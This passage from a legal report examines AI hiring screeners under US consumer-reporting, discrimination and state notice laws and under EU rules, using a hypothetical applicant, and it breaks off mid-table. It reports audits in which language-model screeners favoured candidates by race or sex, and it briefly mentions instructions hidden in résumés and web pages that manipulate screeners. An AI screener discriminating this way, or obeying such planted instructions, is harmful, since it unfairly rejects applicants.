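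Training a model on data from many employers is also a kind of pooling, but it gives Kistler's argument weaker support. It lets the vendor reuse what it has learned about careers in general without having to share her own file between employers.

Who produces the score will probably matter least. The vendor's model does the calculation in all three designs, as Fannie Mae's rules did in *Zabriskie*. The source of the information should matter more, because it determines whether the employer learns anything about the applicant from the vendor.

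### What she would gain if the plaintiffs won

If the court treated the Match Score as a consumer report, an employer using Eightfold would have to ask each applicant for permission on a separate form. The applicant would then know that the software existed and which company ran it. Before rejecting an applicant based even partly on the score, the employer would have to provide a copy of the report. For a job with 300 applicants, that could mean close to 300 copies, though software could send them.

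If the report is just a score, her copy might show only 3.5 out of 5. She could ask Eightfold for the file behind it, but they would probably argue over how many of the hundreds of features fall under the Act's exception for risk scores. She should at least be able to see facts about herself and where they came from.

She could correct those facts. If her file listed the bookkeeper's job as her own, Eightfold would have to investigate and fix it, and the employer could then run the score again if the position was still open. The score itself would be much harder to dispute. A prediction that she has a 3.5-star chance of success can be poorly supported, but nobody can check it against a record the way they could check who her current employer is.

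She also couldn't insist on applying without a score. The Act lets her withhold permission, but an employer can generally reject her for doing so. She wouldn't gain a right to an explanation, a human reviewer or a scoring method that predicts performance well, so a careful agency could still sell a useless score as long as the facts in it were right.

She probably wouldn't receive much money. As a Colorado resident, she could join the proposed nationwide class under the FCRA. Only Californians could join the class under ICRAA, and even they couldn't claim the statute's $10,000 minimum in a class action.

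If Eightfold loses, some other vendors might accept the duties of a consumer reporting agency, as social media screening companies have done since 2011. Others might stop collecting outside data and move to the closed design, especially if the court's reasoning depended on outside sources. That would keep the bookkeeper's profile out of Anna Martin's file, but she would probably have no right to see her score.

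## Mobley v. Workday: does discrimination law reach AI screening vendors?

Consumer-reporting law might let Anna Martin see her score and correct the facts behind it, but it would help little if the software lowered her score because she is 52. Discrimination law forbids that, though Congress wrote it mainly for employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether it also applies to companies that sell screening software.

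Workday is a California company whose software handles job applications for other employers. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success.

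Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The case isn't about reading the open web, and none of these descriptions mentions searching it. But a ruling on who is responsible for a biased screener would also matter to companies whose screeners search the web.

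### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting someone because of race, religion, sex, disability or being over 40. Few employers admit to it, so plaintiffs usually prove it indirectly. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley had to allege that he belonged to a protected group, was qualified and suffered an adverse decision. He also needed evidence that similar people outside the group did better, or some other sign of bias. Showing that a company knew its policy would hurt one group more isn't enough. If a case gets past this stage, the employer can give an innocent reason, and the plaintiff can try to show it is a pretext.

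A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. The plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes significantly worse results for a protected group. The employer can still win by proving that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the plaintiff shows that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. Employers have an easier defence under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

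Disparate impact is usually the better legal theory against software, because a plaintiff can measure a model's results without having to prove that anyone at the vendor intended to discriminate.

### The four-fifths comparison

A common first check is the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination laws, adopted it with other federal agencies in 1978 as part of guidelines on hiring tests. Suppose a screener passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 40 of 200 from another. The pass rates are 30% and 20%, so the second group's rate is about 67% of the first's. Because that is below four-fifths, or 80%, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

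The ratio is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the number of applicants. If both groups had the same chance of passing, luck would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If each group had only 20 applicants, and six passed in one group and four in the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but luck would produce such a gap more than half the time. The rule can also miss real differences. If each group had 20,000 applicants, and the screener passed 30% of one and 25% of the other, the ratio would be a satisfactory 0.83, but luck could hardly explain the gap.

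Even a gap that isn't due to chance doesn't prove discrimination. The groups may differ in relevant experience, the gap may come from another step in the hiring process, or the employer may be able to justify the practice. The 1978 guidelines also don't cover age discrimination, so the rule doesn't formally apply to the largest group in Mobley's case, though they can still use similar statistics.

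### What the judge has decided

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint on January 19, 2024, but let him amend it. He had argued that Workday was an "employment agency", a type of business the discrimination laws cover. According to Law and the Workplace, a law-firm blog, his complaint gave few details about how Workday helped recruit anyone. It also didn't make clear whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

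The ruling of July 12, 2024 is the most important so far. The discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody at the employer had read the application.

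Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She had also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know and so couldn't intend to discriminate, and without agency liability, apparently nobody would be responsible for intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for applying discrimination law to vendors, although it concerns a deliberate scheme and Mobley's surviving claims concern unintended effects.

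Lin rejected the employment-agency theory for good, because Workday screened people who had already applied and did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, though Mobley can ask to restore them if he finds evidence.

The judge accepted Mobley's string of rejections as enough to suggest that the software had caused a disparity. That was a reasonable basis for letting the case continue, but it would be weak evidence at trial. If one application in 50 led to an interview, about 13% of people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews. With hundreds of millions of applications a year, many people of every age and race must have records like Mobley's.

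On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday from September 24, 2020 onward and were "denied employment recommendations". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the applicants were alike in the way that mattered because all of them had allegedly competed under the same biased system. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin pointed out that Candidate Skills Match rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend. She left open whether any rating below "strong" would count too.

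Certification at this stage requires little evidence, and its only direct effect is a notice inviting other applicants to join. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin extended the group in July 2025 to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December approved a plan for the notices.

In the next significant ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs bring claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening from its California headquarters. That connection was enough even for applicants who lived and applied for jobs outside California. Workday could also be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not a particular employer was liable.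 This reasoning might let Anna Martin, who lives in Denver, sue a vendor under California law if it screened her from California.

Lin also kept a claim that the software could infer illness from clues such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as another example. Lin removed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it, a reason unrelated to whether the claim was true.

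None of these rulings decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. The company denies that it did, and says its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

### The hearing in March 2027

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who never sign up. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if the collective is broken up, its members would have to sue individually. Most of them probably wouldn't, since a statistician would usually cost more than a claim over one rejected application is worth.

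Workday's best argument, as reported by Bot Mutiny, is that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. If applicants did equally badly without the feature, it probably didn't cause those outcomes. But people who joined a lawsuit about being rejected were bound to describe rejection at both groups of employers. A more useful test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and with it off.

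That comparison is missing for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't make it because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Graduation dates might serve as a substitute, as they did in an earlier case against Google that Lin cited. Workday also argues that there is no evidence the software scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Applicants could hardly have such evidence themselves, so the dispute is partly about what Workday and its customers have to hand over.

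Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs won't see the results. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge ruled in June that lawyer-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. The ruling doesn't imply that the results were bad, but Workday's assurance can't replace the plaintiffs' own analysis. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early on whether job applicants, as opposed to existing employees, can bring impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, so a victory for the plaintiffs on age could still be overturned on appeal.

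### Which vendors would count as agents

Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor's liability depends on which hiring tasks the employer has delegated to it. Licensed software that scores applicants and recommends whom to interview, as in arrangement B, is much like Workday's. A vendor that sells dossiers, as in arrangement A, is harder to classify. It seems closer to a supplier of information if it reports a rude post and a recruiter decides what to do, but it is effectively rejecting applicants itself if the employer automatically turns down everyone it flags.

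A chatbot's maker is unlikely to be an agent in arrangement C, because the employer hasn't asked it to take over any part of hiring. This matters less than under consumer-reporting law, because the employer is still liable for its own discrimination when it relies on a chatbot. Agency liability would give the applicant another company to sue, often one with better records.

A vendor's defense under consumer-reporting law can weaken its defense under discrimination law. Eightfold presents its scoring as part of the employer's own process to stay outside consumer-reporting law. The more a vendor does this, the more it resembles the employer's agent. It could avoid the conflict by claiming under both laws to be only a tool, like a spreadsheet, but Lin has already refused to treat software that allegedly recommends and rejects candidates that way.

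### Protected traits on web pages

A web search can reveal traits that an applicant deliberately left off her résumé.

| Trait | What a page might show | Main federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | A mosque's list of volunteers | Title VII |
| Age | A graduation year, or photographs of a 50th birthday | ADEA, from age 40 |
| Pregnancy | A gift list for a baby shower | Title VII |
| Disability | A post in a patients' support group | Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) |
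| Ethnicity | Family photographs, or posts in another language | Title VII |

It is generally legal for an employer to come across a web page that reveals an applicant's religion, such as a mosque's list that names them, but not to reject the applicant because of it. An employer can't intentionally reject someone for a religion it doesn't know about. Once a dossier includes the mosque's list, the employer can no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know, even if the recruiter ignored the list. Some employers have therefore paid outside firms to remove such details before recruiters see them.

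Intentional discrimination doesn't require hostility. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. A screener that deducted points for pregnancy because pregnancy predicts time away from work would follow the same kind of reasoning. It is less clear how a court would rule if the model had learned to do this from data without anyone asking for it.

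The best-known experiment on this subject, published by Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong in *Management Science* in 2020, predates language-model screeners. They sent applications to more than 4,000 American employers, who could learn the candidate's religion or sexual orientation only from social media profiles the researchers had created. A gay candidate got as many interview invitations as a straight one. Nationally, a Muslim candidate got about 13% fewer than a Christian one. The gap was statistically significant in Republican areas but not nationwide. Many employers never looked at the profiles, which would have diluted any effect. Applicants would lose that protection if software looked up every one of them.

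Audits of language models have found bias in both directions. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions by converting both to numbers. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested chatbot-style models and found that adding realistic details about the employer led the models to favor Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models could also respond to indirect clues, such as the college a candidate had attended. Discrimination law protects white and male applicants too, so either bias is a legal risk for employers. Both studies varied résumés, not web pages, which usually contain many more clues.

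Identity matching errors could also lead to discrimination claims. Suppose the suburban bookkeeper had posted about her epilepsy and a screener marked Anna Martin down for it. Anna Martin might have a claim under the ADA, which expressly protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. Her claim would be less certain if the posts had been about the bookkeeper's religion, because Title VII has no such wording and courts have disagreed about whether it covers mistaken beliefs.

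### When the accusation is false

Discrimination law would probably not help Anna Martin with the page accusing her of theft. Title VII forbids decisions based on particular traits. It doesn't require employers to be accurate or fair in general, so an employer that believes even an implausible lie about an applicant hasn't violated it.

She would have a claim if the employer treated the accusation differently because of who she was. Ignoring similar pages about men, for example, would be evidence of disparate treatment. The page author's motive would matter much less. Courts sometimes hold an employer responsible when a prejudiced supervisor gives it false information, but an anonymous stranger doesn't work for the employer.

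A policy of rejecting anyone accused of wrongdoing online could also have a disparate impact. The usual example is a policy of rejecting people with criminal records, which some racial groups have more often than others. The EEOC has voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, but plaintiffs can still make the argument in court. To challenge a policy on online accusations, they would need similar evidence about who gets accused, and there seems to be none.

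An argument based on mistaken identity is more promising. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in 2021 that Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans share surnames more often than white Americans do. Matching by name is therefore likely to produce more errors about them. Suppose a screener wrongly flags 3% of one group and 6% of another, and the employer drops everyone it flags. The second group has twice the error rate, but the pass rates are 97% and 94%, a ratio of 0.97, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. A plaintiff would need a large pool of applicants and would have to persuade the court to compare error rates instead of pass rates.

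### When a preference for AI writing could be illegal

People who don't use chatbots aren't a protected group, so a screener's preference for AI-written résumés becomes disparate impact only if protected groups use the favored tools less and the effect is large enough to matter.

The clearest difference is by age. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 25% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of those 65 and over. The difference by gender is less clear. Earlier surveys generally found that women used AI less than men, but in OpenAI's study of its own users, the share with typically female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. These figures are old for such a fast-growing product, and they cover any use, not just writing résumés. An applicant might use a chatbot only for recipes, or never use one but pay a résumé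 service that does.

An invented example shows how large the preference would have to be. Suppose 60% of applicants under 40 and 30% of older applicants have AI write their résumés. Suppose also that the groups are equally qualified and that a résumé written without AI has a 20% chance of passing.

| Chance with an AI-written résumé | Under 40 who pass | 40 and over who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
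| 25% | 23% | 21.5% | 0.93 |
| 40% | 32% | 26% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 44% | 32% | 0.73 |

Even if AI writing doubled an applicant's chances, the ratio would stay just above four-fifths. A screener that reads whole applications should show a weaker preference than the simulated shortlists did, so the first row is probably closest to a real product. A case over such a small gap would need thousands of applicants and records of who used AI, and employers rarely have those records.

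A plaintiff who had that evidence could reasonably argue that a preference for a particular model's wording has nothing to do with payroll accounting. The employer would say it values clear writing, and a court might accept that as a reasonable factor other than age.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday was trying to get the case dismissed, and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted that guidance.

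In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

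A memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to take race into account to avoid unequal results. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the memo's alternative, which would impose liability only when unequal effects give rise to "a strong inference of intentional discrimination". This would turn disparate impact into a way of proving disparate treatment. Few cases about software would meet that standard, because a model can produce unequal results without anyone intending them.

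The memo binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Some coverage described it as declaring disparate-impact liability itself unconstitutional, but it isn't a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The memo focuses on race. It covers age and disability less, and Mobley's claims on those grounds rest on other statutes. One of these, the ADA, expressly restricts hiring criteria that tend to screen out disabled people.

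The EEOC is also moving to remove some of the tools for measuring disparate impact. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workforce. It also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Courts could still calculate the four-fifths ratio, which they never treated as binding.

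If employers test a screener for racial gaps and adjust it, the current administration may accuse them of discriminating by race, but if they don't test, they may not learn of a gap until a private plaintiff finds it. Choosing a screener that is more accurate for all applicants is safer than adjusting scores by group, but employers would still have to test for gaps to know which product to choose.

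### What states and applicants can still do

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal government does. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but it may change little in practice because, as Lin noted in 2024, employers already can't escape federal law by delegating a decision. Illinois has banned the use of AI in hiring where it has a discriminatory effect, and California has added automated decisions to its employment rules.

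New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of pass rates by race and sex. The audits use the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, but they leave out age, and the city doesn't require a passing result. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, so employers may have had little reason to worry about the penalties.

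A private plaintiff can still bring a federal impact claim. An applicant first has to file a complaint with the EEOC, generally within 180 days, or 300 where a state agency also handles such complaints, as in Colorado. She can sue even if the EEOC declines to investigate. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who proves impact but not intent can recover lost pay and get the practice changed, but can't get punitive damages or damages for distress. California's law is more generous, which is one reason the June ruling matters to people outside the state.

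Anna Martin's hardest task would be discovering before the deadline that she had a claim. She would need to know that software had scored her and how it treated other applicants over 40, and she would learn neither from a polite form letter. If the Eightfold plaintiffs won, the permission form would at least let her name the vendor in her complaint, so she wouldn't have to spend years trying to establish which applicants the software had scored, as Workday's opponents have.

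## Notice and correction rights under Colorado, California and European rules

From January 1, 2027, a Colorado employer that rejects Anna Martin partly because of a software score is supposed to tell her so within 30 days. The notice could help her bring a discrimination claim. From the same day, California employers must follow that state's privacy rules on automated decisions. European data-protection law has required more than either state since 2018.

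### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, but it never took effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 because of a legal challenge (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The AI company xAI had brought the lawsuit that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

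On May 14, Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's earlier law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care. Those requirements would have made companies look for problems before a screener rejected anyone. The new law relies much more on rejected applicants to find mistakes afterwards.

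The state's attorney general had to write rules to fill in the details. According to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), his office published a draft on August 11 and a revised one on October 6, then adopted the rules on November 19. As of December 3, the rules were not yet final, and the court order still barred the state from enforcing the new Act until two weeks after the judge ruled in xAI's case.

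### Which hiring decisions count

The Colorado Act covers software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that "materially influences" an employment decision. This means the output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome. The Act protects job applicants who live in Colorado and people elsewhere who apply for opportunities there. It has no exemption for small employers, but freelance work appears to fall outside it.

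Employers often say that a person made the final decision. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently studied substantial other information and had the time and authority to do so. Evidence that a manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples would probably be enough, but a manager who just hired the top name on a ranked list would not meet the test.

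Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October version in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. That version applied the presumption when the output agreed with the decision. Crenshaw said this confused correlation with causation, which is a fair point about any single decision, since a careful recruiter and a good tool will often agree. But only the employer knows what the recruiter read, so it makes sense to require the employer to produce the evidence.

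The presumption may not help an applicant whose score nobody looked at. If Anna Martin was on page nine of a list sorted by score, the employer could say it never reviewed her result. She would have to rely on the Act itself, which expressly mentions ranking as a way to affect an outcome.

The Act leaves a more serious gap for dossiers. It excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person to review, as long as the software doesn't produce a score, ranking, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. If a tool put the theft accusation in a plain summary, the employer could argue that the Act didn't apply, even though the accusation would probably harm her more than a mediocre score. Her best reply would be that the tool makes an inference when it matches a page to her, and another when it changes "alleges that she stole" to "dismissed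 for theft". That seems a good argument, but no court has considered it.

The same exclusion probably covers a recruiter who asks a chatbot what is known about an applicant. Asking which of five applicants to interview is different because the answer is a recommendation. A separate exclusion for general chatbots applies only if nobody intends the chatbot for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using its answers in them. A policy that allows hiring decisions with human review does not seem to be enough.

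### From the rejection to a second look

Before using covered software, the employer must give notice, which can be a prominent link near the application form. The notice doesn't have to mention a web search. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how she can ask for more information. On request, she can learn the software's name, its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The employer must pass on information about the software and its data sources only if the developer has supplied it.

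The Colorado Department of Law's more detailed August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the employer to give the main reasons for the rejection, disclose any score that was among them, and identify any inferences and the data behind them. In one example, a private school turns down an applicant partly because of what software inferred from social media, and the school's notice has to say so.

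The draft also required employers to name each source, including social media companies and data brokers, and to trace brokers' data to its origin. According to Crenshaw, the October version kept this requirement and presumed that employers know where their vendors get data. Crenshaw called it unworkable and asked for categories such as "public records" instead. Tracing every source could be hard for an employer whose vendor searches 50 platforms. But Anna Martin could find the page if she had the name of the complaints site, and a category would be nearly useless to her. Staney's summary of the adopted rules doesn't mention the naming duty, so that duty may have changed.

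The applicant can then ask the employer to correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The August draft had an unusually helpful rule for web material. If the employer got the information from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it is wrong is enough. A complaints page shouldn't count as such a document, since it shows only that somebody made an accusation. The draft based this rule on Colorado's existing privacy rules, so the rule may survive even if the final text is shorter.

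An applicant can also ask for a human review, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. Under the adopted rules, the review must be done without AI assistance, and the employer has 45 days to finish it.

If 5% of the 299 people rejected for one job asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take about a working day. Under the same assumptions, the company in the British regulator's example, with 9,900 rejections, would have 495 reviews to do, taking nearly 250 hours. That company would have a better case that reviewing them all was unreasonable.

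The bigger problem is delay. A rejection notice can take 30 days and a review another 45, so Anna Martin could wait two and a half months even if she replied at once. The August draft called for employers to suspend a rejection during a correction or review "where possible", but few would leave a payroll job empty for that long. If the employer had bought a background report, the FCRA would normally require it to give her a copy before rejecting her.

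### Who enforces the Colorado Act

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice and correction duties. He must normally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, he is unlikely to investigate one accountant's rejection, though he might act on a pattern of complaints about one vendor.

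The Act gives applicants no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. It confirms that both employers and developers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws when covered software influences a decision. Employers must keep records for three years, and a plaintiff in a discrimination case could ask the court to order the employer to produce them.

### Whether a public page counts as personal data

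All these Colorado rights concern "personal data", a term the Act takes from the state's privacy law. The definition excludes information that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made public. It therefore probably excludes Anna Martin's LinkedIn profile, but probably includes the complaints page because she didn't publish it.

The bookkeeper's posts are a harder case because an employer could say it reasonably believed that Anna Martin had posted them herself, so they weren't personal data and she had no right to correct them. The matching error itself would then prevent its correction. A court might doubt that the belief was reasonable if the software had marked the account as unconfirmed. The attorney general's drafts seem to assume that at least some social media material counts as personal data, since they list social media companies among the sources to name, but his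 rules can't override the statute.

California's privacy law has a similar exclusion, which also covers information from "widely distributed media". That might include a newspaper article about someone with the same name as the applicant, though it may not include an obscure complaints site.

### California's two sets of rules

California regulates hiring software through both discrimination law and privacy law. The state Civil Rights Council's employment regulations took effect on October 1, 2025, and apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Their examples include analysing third-party data about applicants. Web dossiers fit that description well, and a recruiter's chatbot search might too.

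California's regulations mostly spell out how existing discrimination law applies to software. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, and testing for bias can count in their favor in a dispute. Applicants can sue after filing a complaint with the state. The June ruling in the Workday case may extend California claims to people who live elsewhere. But the regulations don't require employers to tell applicants about a web search, show them the results or correct errors in those results.

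The California Privacy Protection Agency's privacy rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but gave businesses another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. That deadline had not changed as of November 20, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The rules apply only to fairly large businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households.

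California's rules also apply only when software "substantially replaces" a human decision. Software doesn't do this if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. In Colorado, by contrast, a recruiter who looks at a score creates a presumption that the Act applies. The applicant on page nine may be better protected in California, because nobody analysed her result.

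Before using the software, a covered employer must explain which categories of personal information affect the output and what role a person plays. Afterwards, the applicant can ask how the system processed her information and what it produced. The employer must also let her opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, but this last duty doesn't apply to hiring software that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A résumé scorer could qualify for this exception, but software that compiles a web dossier would be less likely to, since an accusation of theft or a rude post about a politician is weak evidence of whether someone can run a payroll.

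Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's automated-decision rules don't mention correction, but the state's main privacy statute gives residents a right to correct inaccurate information. An applicant can use this right before a decision if she knows what information the employer has about her, and the employer normally has 45 days to respond. She can't sue to enforce the right, but the state privacy agency and the attorney general handle violations.

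### European law on data from elsewhere

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to employers established in the European Union wherever the applicant lives, so it would protect Anna Martin if she applied from Denver for a job in Dublin. It also covers public information, so it mostly doesn't matter who published a page.

Under European rules, an employer that collects information about an applicant from other sources must tell her what kinds of data it has, why it wants them and where they came from, including whether the source was public. It must do this within a reasonable time, and within a month at most. There is an exception if telling her would take disproportionate effort, but an employer that has her email address could hardly use it. In 2017, European regulators advised employers to tell people about social media checks before they apply, and to look only at material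 relevant to the job. The advice isn't binding, but it is a sensible reading of the law.

Under the European rules, an applicant can also ask for a copy of her data and whatever the employer knows about its source. The employer must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. If she disputes the data's accuracy, she can ask the employer to stop using it while it checks. These rights come closer than anything in the Colorado or California laws to letting her correct a dossier before the hiring decision. But the employer has up to a month to send her the notice, and hiring can finish before then.

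The bookkeeper's posts would be easy to correct, but the employer could defend the theft accusation by arguing, as a vendor might under the FCRA, that it had copied the accusation accurately. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. The employer uses the accusation to judge whether the bookkeeper is honest, so accurately copying a false accusation shouldn't be enough. The GDPR also sharply restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which may include an accusation of stealing from a client. If so, the employer might not be allowed to keep the accusation at all.

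The GDPR separately restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. Even then, the employer generally has to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

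Adding a token human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid this restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could easily apply to a vendor's match score that determines who gets an interview. It is less likely to apply to a dossier that a recruiter reads and weighs, but the duties on notice and accuracy still cover it.

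The European rights also apply when a recruiter uses a chatbot, because the employer is still processing the applicant's data by automated means. The applicant can complain to a regulator, which can fine the employer up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can also sue for compensation if she can show that the violation harmed her, and distress can count as harm.

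### The AI Act's recruitment duties

The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. Products on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Developers will have to manage risks, test and document their systems, and build them so that people can oversee them. They will also have to protect against attempts to manipulate a system through its inputs, which should include instructions hidden in résumés and web pages. The Act's accuracy requirement covers a system's overall performance, so a screener could meet it and still treat claims on the complaints page as true.

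Under the EU AI Act, employers will have to tell applicants that they are using an AI hiring system and assign a competent person to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose, which gives an applicant some basis for objecting to a search of anonymous complaints sites. After a harmful decision, she can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a list of the web pages the system read or give her a right to correct them.

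A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because a recruiter could use it to evaluate someone. But a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. An employer that routinely had a chatbot rank applicants might therefore have to document and test it as the developer of a hiring product would. Regulators seem unlikely to apply this to a recruiter looking up one name.

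### Five questions about Anna Martin

To compare the rules, suppose the applicant lives in Colorado for the Colorado Act, lives in California for the two California regimes, and applies to a Dublin employer for the European rules.

| Question | Colorado Act (January 2027) | California employment rules (October 2025) | California privacy rules (January 2027) | GDPR (2018) | EU AI Act (December 2027) |
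|---|---|---|---|---|---|
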